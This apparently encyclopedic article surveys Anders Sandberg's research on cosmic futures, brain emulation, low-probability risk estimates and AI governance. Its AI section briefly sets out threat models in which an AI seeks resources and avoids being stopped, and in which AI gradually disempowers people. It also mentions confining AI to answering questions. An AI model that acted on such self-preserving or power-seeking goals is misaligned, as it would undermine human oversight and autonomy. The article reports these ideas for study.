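On larger scales, the accelerating expansion of the universe limits the material any civilization can ever gather, because it moves distant galaxies out of reach. In FHI's final report, Sandberg counts this among the programme's key insights. He adds that the choice of cosmological model also affects whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in the very long run.

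Sandberg used the same kind of reasoning on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations in such a large universe. In 2016 he, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilizations might be dormant. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. If the surroundings are ten times colder, the same energy can erase up to ten times as many bits. A civilization that mainly wanted to compute could therefore do more computing if it saved its energy until the universe had cooled.

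Two years later Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord offered a simpler answer. So little is known about how often life and intelligence arise that a nearly empty universe remains quite possible, even on optimistic assumptions. If there were a one in three chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a two in three chance that it holds a million civilizations, the average would be about 670,000 civilizations, but an empty sky would not be very surprising.

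Another question is how long a civilization could last. In an 80,000 Hours interview about his planned book, Sandberg considers the possibility that civilizations collapse through bad luck, and concludes that backup civilizations would offer protection. If one collapses, the others can resettle its part of space. FHI's researchers had found that the number of backups can grow surprisingly slowly and still allow indefinite survival.

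Suppose each settlement has a one in ten chance of collapsing in any century, independently of the others, and the survivors always rebuild what was lost. With *n* settlements, the chance that all of them collapse in the same century is 10^−*n*. If *n* stays fixed, this will eventually happen. But if *n* grows as 2 log₁₀ *t*, where *t* is the number of centuries so far, the chance in century *t* is only 1/*t*². A civilization that has two settlements in its tenth century, four in its hundredth and six in its thousandth then has a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever. The settlements would no longer be independent if a war or a hostile AI could spread from one to the next, which is why the balance between attack and defence matters so much.

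Most of the programme's results were supposed to appear in Sandberg's book *Grand Futures*. The 80,000 Hours interviewer called it "hopefully forthcoming", and in April 2024 Sandberg said it was still unpublished. There is no record of its publication since. He gave a talk called "The Path to Grand Futures" at a Foresight event in Europe in 2024.

The Mimir Center's research question closest to Sandberg's earlier work is about the long-term management of outer space. Sandberg attended the center's June 2024 workshop on animals and space, but IFFS credits that year's papers on space to colleagues. Mimir members Karim Jebari and Andrea Asker published one on how the existence of many alien civilizations could prevent a "Hobbesian trap", in which each side attacks because it fears the other will.

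### Whole brain emulation and digital minds

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it functions as that brain does. A scanner would first record the brain's structure in fine detail. Software would then convert the images into a map of neurons and their connections, and a computer would simulate their activity. It is still unclear how much detail is enough, because a wiring diagram alone may not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning.

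FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation on 26 and 27 May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* the following year. Sandberg credits it with seeding a small research community. He later wrote papers on the feasibility of emulation (2013), its dangers (2013, with Peter Eckersley) and its ethics (2014). The ethical problems start well before anyone emulates a person, because researchers would probably begin with animals, and a model accurate enough to behave like a mouse might also be able to suffer like one. With human emulations, someone would also have to decide whether a copy is the same person as the original and who may switch it off.

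In 2023 the Foresight Institute and FHI held a follow-up workshop in Oxford, where many of the original participants met newer researchers to review progress. Sandberg, who helped found the field, judges that many of the "blue-sky visions" of 2007 had become practical reality. He is referring to methods such as microscopy and brain mapping, as nobody has emulated a human brain.

Sandberg stayed involved in emulation after that. In 2024 he spoke on the ethics of emulation at the same European event as the grand futures talk, and gave another talk, "Naysayers Are Your Unpaid Focus Group", at that year's emulation workshop. Foresight gives only the year for these talks, so some may have taken place before FHI closed. Neither emulation talk is credited to IFFS.

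There is no record of a new paper by Sandberg on emulation since April 2024, from IFFS or elsewhere. However, one of Mimir's questions concerns personal identity and emulated minds, and Sandberg's 2025 project used emulation as a case study.

Emulations are one kind of digital mind, a computer system that has subjective experiences. At FHI, Bostrom and Carl Shulman did much of the work on how society should treat such minds, while Sandberg concentrated on emulation. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts about digital minds of all kinds for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median respondent thought it 90 per cent likely that digital minds are possible in principle, and 50 per cent likely that someone would create one by 2050. The respondents considered brain simulations the most likely type to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to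 be machine-learning systems.

If they are right, society will have to settle many of the questions in Sandberg's 2014 paper for AI systems before anyone emulates a human. Those questions would also be harder to settle for AI systems, because an emulation at least copies a brain that clearly had experiences. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already considered digital minds plausible or important.

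### Low-probability, high-impact risks

In 2008 physicists were preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it could create a black hole or another object that would destroy the Earth. That April, Sandberg used an FHI whiteboard to estimate how fast such objects would grow inside a planet. Official safety studies put the risk extremely low. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examined how far such low estimates can be trusted.

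Their central point is that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, so that P(X|A) is 10⁻⁹. The argument looks very solid, and there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in ten thousand. The formula gives

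P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

This is about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the result.

The paper's example sets P(X|not A) at one in a thousand, which makes P(X) just over one in a million. P(X|not A) is usually the hardest of the numbers to estimate, and changing it by a factor of ten changes the result by nearly as much. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing overconfidence than for finding the true risk. It also applies to claims that something is impossible, since P(X|A) can be zero while P(X) is not.

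The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which calculated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious errors must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction, so one in a thousand is a rather optimistic figure.

To find where an argument might fail, the authors divide it into a theory (T), a model derived from it (M) and the calculations (C). For an asteroid, the theory might be Newton's mechanics. The model would include the asteroid's measured position and speed, and a decision on whether to include the pull of other planets. The theory and model need only be adequate for the purpose, while the calculations must be correct. If calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds,

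P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If a theory is 99.9 per cent certain to be adequate, and the model and calculations are each 99 per cent certain, there is about a 2 per cent chance that at least one of them is flawed. The paper gives many examples of calculation errors. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on them.

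One objection is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. According to the paper, this is true of risks in general. But when the stated probability is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up. For a stated risk of 10 per cent, the correction would hardly matter.

Another objection is that the problem seems hopeless because no argument can rule out its own failure. The paper argues that adding a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only once in a million cases. In the example above, the possibility of error would then add one in ten billion to the risk, which is less than the original estimate. But real arguments are seldom so independent. Two safety studies that use the same theory of particle physics would both fail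 if that theory were inadequate.

Sandberg studied other ways risk estimates go wrong. In 2010 he, Ćirković and Bostrom described an "anthropic shadow" over the historical record. People can study only a past that allowed them to exist, so a catastrophe that would have prevented human evolution can't appear in Earth's history, however likely it was. Counting past disasters can therefore make the worst ones seem rarer than they are.

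Mimir's research questions include great uncertainty, decision-making and strategic planning, which fit Sandberg's work on model uncertainty well. As with space, however, the papers on these topics in the 2024 report are by his colleagues. Joe Roussos published on how people should revise their beliefs when they become aware of new possibilities, and H. Orri Stefánsson on the precautionary principle. Sandberg's IFFS profile still lists misleading risk models as a research interest, but there is no record of a new paper by him on model uncertainty.

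Sandberg has continued to discuss existential risks. In the unNatural Selection interview, given after the institute closed, he calls AI that does not share human goals his main worry and considers engineered pandemics very dangerous. He thinks natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes are much less likely to wipe out humanity. By his definition, a disaster that killed 99 per cent of people would not be existential if the survivors could recover, but a permanent global surveillance state could be.

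### Artificial intelligence and its governance

Sandberg wrote about AI at FHI long before language models became useful. In 2011 he and Bostrom surveyed experts on when machines would reach human-level intelligence, an early example of a now common kind of survey. The following year he, Armstrong and Bostrom examined whether developers could keep a powerful AI safe by confining it to answering questions. He left most governance work to Allan Dafoe's team.

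In recent years, Sandberg's main contribution to the subject has been his argument about whether people will keep their freedom. He was already presenting it in Stockholm before FHI closed. In *Serf's up*, an IFFS seminar published in October 2023, he compared advanced AI to Leviathan, the all-powerful ruler that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought necessary for peace (Sandberg, 2023). The announcement described him as a researcher at both IFFS and FHI.

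The argument starts from the claim that people often fail to coordinate, sometimes with disastrous results such as wars and famines, because each person can know and work out only so much. In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a later talk for the Foresight Institute, Sandberg treats laws, markets and even queues as tools that help a society think, which extends the idea behind his enthusiasm for whiteboards. A queue, for example, settles who goes first without anyone having to negotiate.

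Sandberg argues that if institutions can extend human thinking, so can software, and that AI may eventually do it better. Until now these institutions have relied on people who make their own decisions. If an AI could coordinate the economy without relying on such people, material welfare might no longer depend on individual autonomy. Sandberg sees two ways for people to lose control. AI systems could gradually disempower them against their wishes, or people could find it rational to give up their autonomy in exchange for peace and prosperity. He calls the second "the serfdom conclusion" and asks whether humanity can have the benefits of better coordination and still keep "a liveable niche".

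Stockholm University's *Law, Singletons, and Leviathan*, a research project that lists Sandberg as a member, applies the same idea to legal values. Free markets need individuals who can make their own choices, so equality before the law and personal liberty have served an economic purpose as well as a moral one. If a computer could run the economy better than a market, the economic reason for these values would disappear. The project examines whether society should then discard them, a conclusion it describes as "seemingly unattractive".

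People who value freedom for its own sake can reject the argument without denying that AI might run the economy better. But the practical danger remains, because governments and companies may protect people's freedom less carefully once they no longer depend on it. The argument also assumes that an AI could learn what people want without observing their free choices, which is uncertain. The Stockholm project claims only a "non-negligible probability" that such a system will outperform markets.

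This work is spread across several institutions. IFFS hosted the 2023 seminar, Stockholm University lists the legal project, and the Foresight Institute published the talk and a 2025 talk called "AI & Leviathan". None of them credits the work to Mimir, and its subject is closer to PRESCIENT's than to Mimir's.

In *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), an essay that the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences published on 16 November 2026, Sandberg urges Swedish decision-makers to take AI companies' warnings seriously. He thinks the developers mean what they say, though politicians and financiers tend to assume that such warnings serve a hidden purpose. In his view, policymakers in Washington and Beijing are beginning to realize that the warnings are sincere, but those in Brussels are not yet.

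The essay is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, but few people took it seriously while AI could hardly program. Sandberg cites figures from Anthropic that put the share of its research projects led by AI at about 1 per cent early in 2026 and 26 per cent in August. He warns that this does not improve the results proportionally, since AI can easily produce a lot of unnecessary code. But companies can start more AI researchers cheaply and within moments, which they cannot do with people.

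Sandberg bases much of the case that AI is dangerous on discussions among futurists in the 1990s and later at FHI. An AI could have almost any goal, and acquiring resources and avoiding being stopped would help with most of them. Self-improvement shortens the time between AI people can easily outwit and AI they cannot. It also encourages a race in which developers who believe only the winner will keep any control have a strong reason to neglect safety. Sandberg adds that the risks do not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, since terrorists, hackers and authoritarian states already use AI.

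Two months earlier, on 10 September 2026, Sandberg had recorded an interview with IT-säkerhetspodden that sounds much more cheerful. The host, Erik Zalitis, introduces him as someone who is not worried about AI and sees its problems as solvable. Sandberg complains that the killer robot from the Terminator films is a poor image of AI risk. He cites the futurist Fred Polak, who argued in the 1950s that societies think about the future through a few shared images and find it hard to create new ones. Sandberg says people who are tired of the Terminator now often use the robot from *Ex Machina*, which is less physically dangerous but more mysteriously threatening.

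The host's description fits poorly with the essay and with Sandberg's statement to unNatural Selection that AI is his main worry. The difference is partly in emphasis. Sandberg also said in that interview that people create the greatest risks and can therefore choose to manage them, so he can be optimistic about solutions while insisting that governments act soon.
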